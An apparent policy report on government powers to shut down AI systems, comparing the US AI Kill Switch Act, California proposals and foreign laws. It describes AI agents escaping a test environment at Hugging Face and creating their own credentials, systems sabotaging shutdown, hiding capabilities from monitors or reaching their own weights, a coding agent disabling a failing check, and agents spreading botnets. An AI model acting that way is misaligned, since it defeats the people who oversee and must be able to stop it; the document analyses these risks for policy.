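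Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) applies the revenue test to the particular system. On that reading, the bill would not cover a company's first such model in its year of release, however dangerous it was, because the model had earned nothing the year before. The bill probably wouldn't cover the hacking agent in the Brown University example either, since a mid-sized firm is unlikely to have earned $500 million from it. The bill could cover the developer of the underlying model, but that developer has no control over the firm's copy.

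### What companies would have to be able to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. These capabilities cover the model and access to it, but not the chips, the power supply or the rented servers on which someone else's agent may be running.

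The bill puts less emphasis on gentler measures. The secretary would have to consider requiring a graduated framework, under which a company might slow a model's output, limit its computing power, disable one capability, or move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu's office says the bill establishes such a framework, but the secretary could consider one and reject it. The timetable is also odd, because the binding rules are due after 90 days, while the department's voluntary shutdown standards, which might help companies comply, are due after 180.

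### When the government could order a stop

The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines this as any of four events outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
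- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second of the four events requires deaths or damage, so the secretary would not always have to wait for a disaster. But one of the four must already have happened. If researchers showed that a released model could guide someone through building a biological weapon, but nobody had yet tried, the secretary could not use this power to order the company to withdraw the model, because a credible risk is not an incident. Excluding structured testing tightens the limit further, since testing is where developers look hardest for dangerous behaviour.

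The bill mentions credible risk only in the graduated framework that the secretary must consider when writing rules. Some descriptions of the bill miss this. In the press release, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a power over models that put human life or the economy at risk.

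The bill also fits poorly with the incidents its sponsors cite. It covers systems offered to third parties, but the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and, as Broadband Breakfast notes, involved a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that an agent that has broken out of its test environment is no longer in structured testing, but the unreleased model would still not be a commercial service. In Anthropic's case, the government was worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, and the company said no harm had been shown. That looks more like a risk than a covered incident.

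The reporting deadline is another weakness. A company would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it, which is a long delay for an emergency power. California's SB 53 already requires disclosure within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The secretary could learn of an incident sooner by other means, and could investigate and subpoena documents. But the bill provides no formal channel for users, victims or outside researchers to report incidents, so it leaves Perez's last question largely to the company.

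### Orders, appeals and penalties

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require any of the four capabilities, or other action proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and report to Congress. Perez found no other proposal that requires a company to preserve the weights and records, which investigators would need to work out what went wrong.

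A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, no expiry date for the order and no test for when the model may return. Perez recommends that every shutdown order state its reasons, lapse after a short period unless officials show a fresh need for it, and name the conditions for restarting.

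Ordinary violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company that just met the revenue threshold would take in about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the maximum emergency penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with 50 times that revenue, the same penalty would be less than a third of a day's revenue. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovery.

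The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. His position improved on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post.

A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Congress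 is therefore deciding both whether to create such a power and which department would hold it.

### California's two attempts

California nearly required a shutdown capability two years earlier. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. A full shutdown meant halting the training run, the model and every derivative the developer controlled. Some operators of computing clusters would also have needed this capability. In these respects the bill went further than the AI Kill Switch Act, but it let companies decide whether to shut down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

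Newsom returned to the idea after the incidents of summer 2026 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The executive order he signed on 18 September gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes to state law, but did not itself create a shutdown power. The recommendations were to include a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually verifying its effectiveness (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026).

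The state announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and demonstrate that they can shut down their models.

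Demonstrating the capability in advance is an improvement on the federal bill, which specifies only checks that come after a company says it has carried out an order. An untested switch may fail the first time anyone needs it. Keeping the state's power in reserve also makes sense because the developer usually knows its systems best, though officials would need a way to tell a refusal from a slow response.

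Government shutdown powers still need legislation. California's legislators return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Some of the largest AI companies are based in California, so a state shutdown order could cut off access to a model for users across the country and abroad.

### Stop powers in other countries

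Perez examined 40 instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain binding requirements to stop something or be able to stop it. Only the European Union's AI Act, one of Korea's two framework laws and Vietnam's AI law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others provide for measures such as suspending a service or revoking a licence to use a system. No instrument in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply.

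The count somewhat understates the powers that exist in law. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, though Texas officials can already suspend the authorisation of an unsafe automated vehicle. Several of the instruments without a binding stop requirement, such as the OECD's AI principles, are not binding at all. His finding about what the seven contain is more informative than the ratio of seven to 40.

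In the European Union, private companies hold the power to stop a running system. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop button. The person the customer assigns to oversee the system may press it, but no public authority may. Under Article 26(5), a company using such a system must suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. Perez objects that the company decides for itself whether there is such a reason, usually without being able to inspect the model.

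In the EU, national authorities can order the withdrawal or recall of an AI system that breaks the rules, but only after evaluating it. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are substantial, but they are better suited to dealing with a defective product than to stopping an AI agent during a cyberattack on hospitals.

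Korea lets officials order an emergency shutdown before anyone is hurt. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate one to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies install a shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to use one it never built. It is also unclear who would take charge, since so many agencies hold the power. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how emergency shutdown might work and lets the minister, after an investigation, order a company to end a violation.

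The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, and its government has rejected an amendment that proposed a shutdown power.

| Measure | Who decides on a stop | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | In House committee |
| SB 1047, California | Developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Vetoed in 2024 |
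| California's 2026 recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Awaiting legislation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Customer's human overseer | The overseer's judgement | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Company using the system | Reason to think its use may present a risk | Enacted |
| Korea, Article 60 | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Enacted |
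| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developer, provider or state agency | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |

### Attackers and broken services

Opponents warn that a mechanism for halting a widely used model would attract hackers. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an op-ed against the federal bill, opens with an imagined AI that locks its operators out of its servers and then attacks air traffic control. A switch that worked through those servers would be useless. An external override might work, but anyone who stole access to it could shut down a service that millions of people rely on.

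Under the bill, however, the company rather than the government would carry out the shutdown. Companies that host their own models can already take them offline, so most of what an attacker could target exists today. The stop order would add a new weakness, because an attacker might impersonate the department, and a company facing penalties of $20 million a day might not spend long checking. The bill does not require companies to authenticate stop orders, although the secretary's rules could. Perez wants authentication done by means that the AI system cannot reach. The security objection is much stronger against chips that need regular permission to run.

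A shutdown could also do more damage than the incident that prompted it. If hospitals, banks and utilities rely on a model, shutting it down interrupts all of them, including those the incident never affected. The bill directs the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and its graduated measures include moving to a backup. But an emergency order has to be proportionate only to the incident, and the bill does not require the secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would cause when issuing one.

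That drafting fault is easy to correct. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when shutting a model down, and Congress could put the same duty on the secretary. The deeper remedy, which Perez proposes, is for essential services to keep fallbacks that do not depend on AI. A hospital that cannot function without a particular model would be in danger from ordinary outages even if the government had no shutdown powers.

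### Abuse of the power

A government that can shut down a company's main product can use the threat to get other things it wants. The bill's definitions are broad enough to allow this. A loss-of-control scenario requires only that a system pursue an unintended goal, with no minimum level of harm, and current models fairly often do this in small ways. A coding agent that quietly disables a failing check so that its work appears finished might qualify. A hostile secretary could probably find a covered incident at any large developer. The main protection would be the requirement that a shutdown be proportionate, which a court might not examine until the shutdown had already caused damage.

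An order may also require suspending an individual user whom the secretary has identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the service's terms. The public might struggle to find out why a user was suspended, because the bill exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws.

Supporters reply that officials have already stopped a model without any of the bill's safeguards, and that a defined power, with a report to Congress and a way to challenge it in court, is better than an improvised one. This is unconvincing because the bill would leave the improvised power in place. It adds a section to the Homeland Security Act but doesn't change export-control law, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could use export controls again. To limit abuse, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to stop a model on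 safety grounds, narrow the definition of an incident, and give orders an expiry date.

### Rivals abroad

The remaining objection is that the bill would burden American companies but not their foreign competitors. Customers might prefer a supplier whose service the US government cannot interrupt. The secretary also could not, in practice, stop a dangerous model run from another country, even though the bill allows investigations abroad where other law permits.

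Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, answers that "brakes are the reason cars go fast," arguing that developers who can control their agents will win customers their competitors can't. He offers no evidence for this, and if it were reliably true, companies would need less persuading. Supporters can more easily show that the burden is modest, because the bill applies only to companies with large revenues from the technology, and those that can already halt their models would have little to build.

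Foreign companies are also less free than the objection assumes. Chinese regulators can order a generative AI service to suspend operations if its provider refuses to correct illegal content or if the case is serious. Since July 2026, providers of AI services that imitate human companionship have also had to limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat. Perez points out that these rules exist mainly to control information and do not cover how to interrupt an agent, but they still leave a Chinese provider more exposed to a government shutdown than an American one.

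The objection is stronger for open-weight models. If a foreign developer publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, American officials have no single company to order to shut it down, and the bill as drafted covers only companies that operate a system and offer it as a service. The secretary may consider how developers release weights when revising the definitions, but widening them could not bring back weights already published.

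## The case for rules that change more slowly than AI

Congress could meet many of the objections to the AI Kill Switch Act by redrafting it. Some critics object to AI legislation more broadly. They think lawmakers should pass few AI statutes, pass them late, and then leave them in place long enough for people to rely on them. Several arguments support this view, though not all lead to the same recommendation, and most depend on the assumption that people can later correct whatever goes wrong before lawmakers act.

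### Early laws contain mistakes and are hard to repeal

The legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that legislators regulate technology too hastily more often than too slowly. Legislators who write a law early know little about how people will use the technology, so they get details wrong. These mistakes last because companies reorganise their business around the law and some people come to earn their living from it.

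Dickinson and Frazier's main AI example is the computing threshold. New York's RAISE Act and California's vetoed SB 1047 both set the strictest oversight for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Dickinson and Frazier object that such a threshold soon covers many more models than its drafters intended, and that computing power may be a poor guide to danger. The AI Kill Switch Act partly avoids the first problem because its threshold is in dollars, and $100 million buys more computing each year, but it still treats expensive models as the dangerous ones.

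A mistaken rule in a large market can also spread beyond it. California once set a flammability rule for furniture fabric, and manufacturers followed it across the United States. Flame retardants that may be toxic became very common in homes, and people understood the harm to health only later.

Thierer, in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, cites a 2017 Deloitte survey to show how long rules last. It found that the US government had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. The survey supports the claim that mistakes persist, but it doesn't show how many of the unchanged regulations needed changing, since some rules, such as one on the width of fire exits, can work well for decades.

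Thierer complains that government freezes its rules once it has made them. He wants officials to be slow to enact binding rules, but he doesn't want those rules to change slowly. For most technologies, he prefers soft law because it is easier to revise.

The argument depends heavily on how long a bad law lasts. Suppose an early law prevents a harm but also does $1 billion of needless damage a year, and stays in force for 20 years. Suppose also that by waiting three years, legislators could write a law that prevents the harm without the damage. The early law would do $20 billion of needless damage in total, so waiting is better unless the harm would cost more than about $6.7 billion in each of the three years. This is why people who expect bad laws to last for decades are willing to tolerate a good deal of harm while they wait for a better one.

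The calculation assumes that the harm stops when the better law takes effect, and that legislators can still pass that law. The Collingridge dilemma is a reason to doubt the second assumption, since a technology gains defenders as it spreads.

### Law that people can follow

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a different reason for slow change in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He argued that law can guide people's behaviour only if they can find out what it requires and plan around it, and he set out eight requirements. Laws must be general, public, clear, consistent with one another and possible to obey. They should rarely apply to past conduct, officials must enforce them as written, and they must stay reasonably constant over time.

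The story includes a version of the pacing problem. Rex's code takes so long to prepare that it is out of date by the time it comes into force. He then amends it daily, and his subjects can't keep up. Fuller thought that frequent changes do much the same harm as retroactive laws, because both upset the plans of people who relied on the law as it stood.

AI developers make plans of this kind. Before starting a long training run, a developer needs to know what the law will require when the run ends. Frequent changes to the law also favour big companies. *The Federalist* No. 62 (1788), which historians usually attribute to James Madison, warned that unstable laws give an advantage to "the sagacious, the enterprising, and the moneyed few". A leading AI company can employ lawyers to follow monthly amendments, but a small firm that builds on its models probably can't.

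Fuller treated constancy as a matter of degree and accepted that it could conflict with his other requirements for law. A law can also stop making sense while its wording stays the same, as the American air-pollution requirements did when the ozone limit they were based on changed.

His argument therefore supports announcing changes in advance and making them at predictable times, but not going without an AI statute. Having no statute can be just as unpredictable, as Anthropic found when it received the June export-control order.

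### Deliberation, panic and capture

Even people who want AI law to move faster see some value in delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared American politics to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, but added that legislation is often slow for good reasons, because governments have grave powers and should rarely use them in haste. Hearings and votes in two chambers give the people a law would affect a chance to object. Those who lose the vote may also accept the result more readily if they were heard.

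Delay also gives fear time to subside. Dickinson and Frazier describe a cycle in which a new technology causes wonder, then anxiety, then legislation. Elevators went through this cycle and became subject to extensive regulations and case law despite many successful demonstrations. David Sacks, who helps lead President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, sees the same happening with AI. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

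Delay probably protects better against panic than against capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, though supporters of delay expect it to help with both. A hurried bill may contain clauses that lobbyists wrote and nobody else read, but a long delay gives companies more time to lobby, and the companies grow richer as their products spread.

A legislature can be slow without deliberating. Thierer describes a Congress that is short of staff and time, gives technology bills low priority, and leaves hard questions to agencies. Waiting doesn't make the eventual law more legitimate if nobody is studying the question in the meantime.

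Until there is a law, company executives make the decisions. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and observes that "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" are racing for customers and investors' money. Nobody elected those executives, so people who value deliberation have reason to worry about what happens in the meantime.

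### Pace layers

The writer Stewart Brand suggested that a healthy society needs parts that move at different speeds. In *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), he divided civilisation into six "pace layers", which from fastest to slowest are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. People in the fast layers try many things, most of which fail, while the slow layers preserve what works and absorb the shocks. If AI law changed as often as AI products do, it would follow passing industry trends and offer little stability.

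Brand warned that a sudden change of governance can bring a catastrophic revolution, as in France and Russia, and that commerce can destroy forests and fisheries when it imposes its own pace on nature. The slow layers therefore have to be strong enough to restrain the fast ones. People who cite pace layers as a reason to leave AI companies alone leave out this need for restraint.

Pace layers are an analogy, so legislators can't use them to decide how fast AI law should change. The analogy also depends on failures in the fast layers being small enough for the slow ones to absorb. When a phone app fails, its investors lose money and legislators have time to learn from the failure. An AI system that disabled hospitals and courts across a country would damage the institutions that are supposed to learn from such failures.

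### Leaving new cases to the courts

Disputes about AI reach the courts whether or not legislatures act. Dickinson and Frazier want the default to be the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case. One of their examples is defamation. Liability for a false and damaging statement has always depended on whether someone was at fault for releasing it, not on whether a person wrote it, so courts can apply the same test to a company whose model produces one.

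After an accident involving an autonomous machine, a court would also ask familiar questions: whether the design was defective, whether the maker gave adequate warnings and whether an operator was careless. If the machine is too complex for the victim to prove exactly what went wrong, the court can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself.

Dickinson and Frazier also argue that lawsuits bring out facts about failures that no legislator could have predicted, and that plaintiffs want compensation for real losses rather than political credit. They add that judges avoid deciding more than the facts require, so they can apply a broad duty such as reasonable care to machines nobody has yet imagined.

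Case law fits badly with Fuller's argument for constancy, because a developer may learn what counted as reasonable care only when a judge rules on something it did years earlier. Dickinson and Frazier accept that courts can be slow but argue that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in a mistake. That is a good answer when the defendant can compensate the victims and other companies have time to change their behaviour.

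### Harm that nobody can undo

All of these arguments weaken if AI could do permanent harm, or do harm before a legislature can act. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* imagined a group of agents that behaved as badly as those that broke into Hugging Face but had greater abilities. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In June he had written that Congress can take several years to act. If both estimates are right, a legislature that started work when the danger became obvious would finish long after the damage was done.

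This is one executive's forecast, and the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But even a fairly small chance of such a harm would change the earlier calculation about waiting. In that example, waiting three years meant three years of harm. If the harm is permanent, the better law comes too late to end it, and the harm from waiting has no obvious limit.

Advocates of restraint accept part of this. Thierer writes that precautionary limits are most justifiable when harms are, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and that existential risks need more immediate attention than other concerns. Dickinson and Frazier would allow narrow, temporary statutes where "truly novel, systemic risks" emerge. They disagree with people like Amodei mainly about whether AI already poses such dangers and how much evidence legislators need before acting.

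An early law can be useless even if the danger it targets is irreversible. Amodei gives this as the reason Anthropic first supported only transparency requirements. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected serious risks but couldn't tell what form they would take, so detailed rules might have burdened developers without addressing the real dangers. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing and giving the government power to block a model's release.

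Slowing the technology can also cause permanent losses. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If faster AI would lead to such cures sooner, some people will die because it was slowed.

### Whether liability law is enough

Defenders of slow law have three main replies to the problem of irreversible harm. Sacks gave one in September, when he argued that product liability law and market pressure already discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He rejected an approval process that would replace liability.

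The prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful, but that incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds what a company owns and can insure. A developer worth $10 billion faces bankruptcy whether its model does $10 billion of damage or $500 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger loss. Victims also have to show who was responsible, which would be hard if the agent that harmed them ran on a stolen copy of a model.

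Constantin presents Europe as having reached the same conclusion as Sacks. From 9 December 2026, EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove negligence. But the EU had to change its law to do this, which makes its example poor support for the view that existing law is sufficient. The EU also has the AI Act, which regulates developers directly.

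Dickinson and Frazier point out that the common law has coped with complex technologies before, including aviation and pharmaceuticals. But American aircraft and drugs also need a regulator's approval before sale, which is why Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. It is therefore unclear how much of airliners' good safety record is due to the courts.

### Whether a shutdown power covers the gap

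The second reply is that officials could use an emergency shutdown power to deal with whatever slow law has missed. Such a power does complement slow law in some ways. Legislators don't have to predict every way a system might go wrong, and officials can lift a mistaken order within days, whereas a bad statute may last for decades.

A shutdown would stop only some of the harms people worry about. It could end a cyberattack by an agent running on known servers. But it couldn't take back instructions for making a biological weapon once a model had given them out, and it would do little against the botnet Amodei fears, because the agents would be running on other people's hijacked computers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would also have to wait for a qualifying incident.

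Relying heavily on emergency orders would also lose much of what people value in slow law. Developers couldn't plan around orders that an official might issue at any time, and Rex's subjects had a similar complaint. A single official would decide within hours questions that supporters of deliberation want many people to discuss for months.

### Calls to slow AI development

The third reply is to slow AI to a speed that institutions can keep up with, and many people in the industry now want at least the option. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the letter launched with 1,134 signers, including chief executives and chief scientists. The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324.

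The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow progress alone.

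Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. An AI company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and the world gains little safety because the rivals carry on.

Amodei signed the letter and went further on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly agents could behave. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Now, he argued, researchers could use an extra year or two to make dangerous failures much less likely.

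His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify the other side was complying.

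In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation to put some of this into effect, but still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he instead proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The aim is to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results.

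The government could also block a company's internal training run, even if the company had no plans to release the model. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes this as close to a licence to train. A qualified agency would hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

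Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, which it calls experimental. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can evidently slow down a little by itself, but a 90-day wait for every model would use up most of a lead of a few months.

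### How much time legislators would gain

A wait of 60 to 90 days would do little to help a legislature keep up with AI. Suppose that developers would otherwise produce a new generation of models every six months, and that a 90-day wait lengthened each cycle to nine. In the three years Congress might take to pass a major law, there would be four new generations instead of six, and the models legislators were writing rules for would still be out of date before the rules took effect. The wait would most help people who can use a few extra weeks, such as safety engineers and evaluators testing a model before its developer uses it to help build the next one.

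The proposal also depends on Congress acting quickly at least once. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that the industry's warnings were meeting political resistance in Washington. VandeHei and Allen found still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but Amodei wrote that only a legal requirement could ensure every company complied.

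Passing one law that sets a fixed waiting period is easier than keeping up with every new model. The law could stay in force for years, which might suit people who want law to be constant. But Congress would again risk making mistakes early, because it would have to define a frontier model and decide what counts as using one to develop another. A loose definition might achieve nothing, while a strict one could stop much of a company's work if its engineers rely on the newest model for ordinary programming.

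Some of the industry's leaders haven't asked for a law. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would raise these limits only after proving that their safeguards work. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman proposed no waiting period, enforcement or role for government.

### Sacks on cartels and capture

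Sacks responded to the September essay by arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can agree not to build superintelligence if they don't want it. He objected to suspending the antitrust laws that protect competition so that the two companies could "form a cartel".

This doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each company would be tempted to break the agreement and nobody could enforce it. Antitrust law may also be an obstacle, since agreements between competitors to produce less are generally suspect. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sacks's suspicion is still reasonable, because an agreement to slow down for safety could also keep prices high and newcomers out.

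In November Sacks called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that these costs are too high for the many small, customised models that businesses use. This objection would be strong against a law that covered every model, but Amodei's June proposal required testing only above a threshold of computing power, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a model can probably afford an audit. A legislature would have to keep the threshold high as computing got cheaper, which is the difficulty Dickinson and Frazier identified.

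Leaving out small models is also risky, since people can download some of them and remove their safeguards. Amodei has moved towards Sacks's position on liability. Amodei's November outline would not let companies use compliance as a defence against lawsuits, according to Parekh.

Like Sacks, Karpf distrusts Anthropic's motives, but he draws a different conclusion. He pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved the existing order would suit it well. Karpf worries about who sets the pace, and he accepts that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse. A public agency with power over all the companies would partly address that concern, whereas voluntary restraint would leave the decision with the executives he distrusts.

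### Losing ground to China

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would threaten both. China already leads in open-weight models, and he reports that people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. If American developers had to be able to withdraw any model that proved dangerous, they could hardly publish weights.

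Downloads measure how popular a model is and are weak evidence of how close its developer is to the frontier. Open-weight publishing does conflict with the requirement to keep control of a model after release, but not with slower development. A country could delay its most capable models and still publish the weights of weaker ones.

The risk of losing the lead at the frontier depends on how large the lead is. If American companies were nine months ahead and lost three months with each generation of models, a rival that kept its own pace would catch up after three generations. The lead would last longer if the rival depended on copying American models, because the rival would slow down too.

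Amodei shares the fear that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips to China while seeking a safety agreement with its government. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but would not oblige either country to slow down.

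## The case for broad principles over detailed rules

A compulsory wait between generations of AI models would give legislators little extra time, so some lawyers prefer laws that need less updating. Legislators would state an aim, such as keeping risks to an acceptable level, and leave the wording alone for decades. The text would be as stable as Fuller wanted, while regulators and courts worked out how it applied to each new system.

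Since 1974, Britain's main workplace-safety statute has required employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament chose those words before offices had personal computers, and they apply just as well to a warehouse full of robots. Lawyers call such a duty technology-neutral because it doesn't depend on a particular machine or method.

### What rules and principles cost

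*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the law professor Louis Kaplow, is the best-known economic analysis of the choice between rules and principles. It compares what each kind of law costs to write and to apply. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle.

A detailed rule takes more work to write than a broad principle, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance, but it is easier to apply. Under a principle, each person has to judge what is reasonable, and a court may have to judge it again. Rules therefore suit common situations, where lawmakers do the research once and many people use the result.

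Some invented figures illustrate how the pace of technology affects the choice. Suppose a rule takes 12 units of work to write and 0.1 each time someone applies it, while a principle takes 2 to write and 0.3 to apply. After *n* cases, the rule has taken 12 + 0.1*n* units and the principle 2 + 0.3*n*, so the totals are equal at 50 cases. With 20 cases a year, the rule takes less work overall only if it stays valid for more than two and a half years.

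| Five years at 20 cases a year | Writing | Applying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that stays valid throughout | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Principle | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Rule that lawmakers rewrite every year | 60 | 10 | 70 |

The rule is the cheapest option if it lasts, but otherwise it is by far the most expensive. The number of cases also matters. A "case" here is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires, and very few reach a court. At 200 cases a year, the rule would recover its cost in three months, so even a short-lived rule can be worthwhile for something companies do constantly.

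The example leaves out the harm that mistakes cause. People may follow an outdated rule into danger before anyone changes it, and a company may misjudge what a principle requires. The example also assumes that a principle never gets easier to apply, although each ruling gives later companies some guidance. If rulings cut the cost of applying the principle to 0.1 after 30 cases, the principle would have cost 11 units by then and the rule 15, and the rule would never become the cheaper option. But old rulings help only if new systems resemble the old ones, which is less likely when the technology changes quickly.

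Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and principles from the choice between simple and complex law. One problem with computing thresholds is that a single number is a crude measure of danger. A more complex rule could combine computing power with test results and the number of users. It would fit the risk better, but it would take more work to write and have more parts that could go out of date.

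### A duty to be able to stop

Suppose that in 2023 legislators had required every chatbot company to build a switch that took its public service offline. The rule would have been clear and easy to check, but it would not have affected the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were running in OpenAI's research systems. A rule written after that incident might require developers to halt a model's output within a minute of an order. OpenAI's Control Room would comply, but the rule would not cover credentials that an agent had created for itself.

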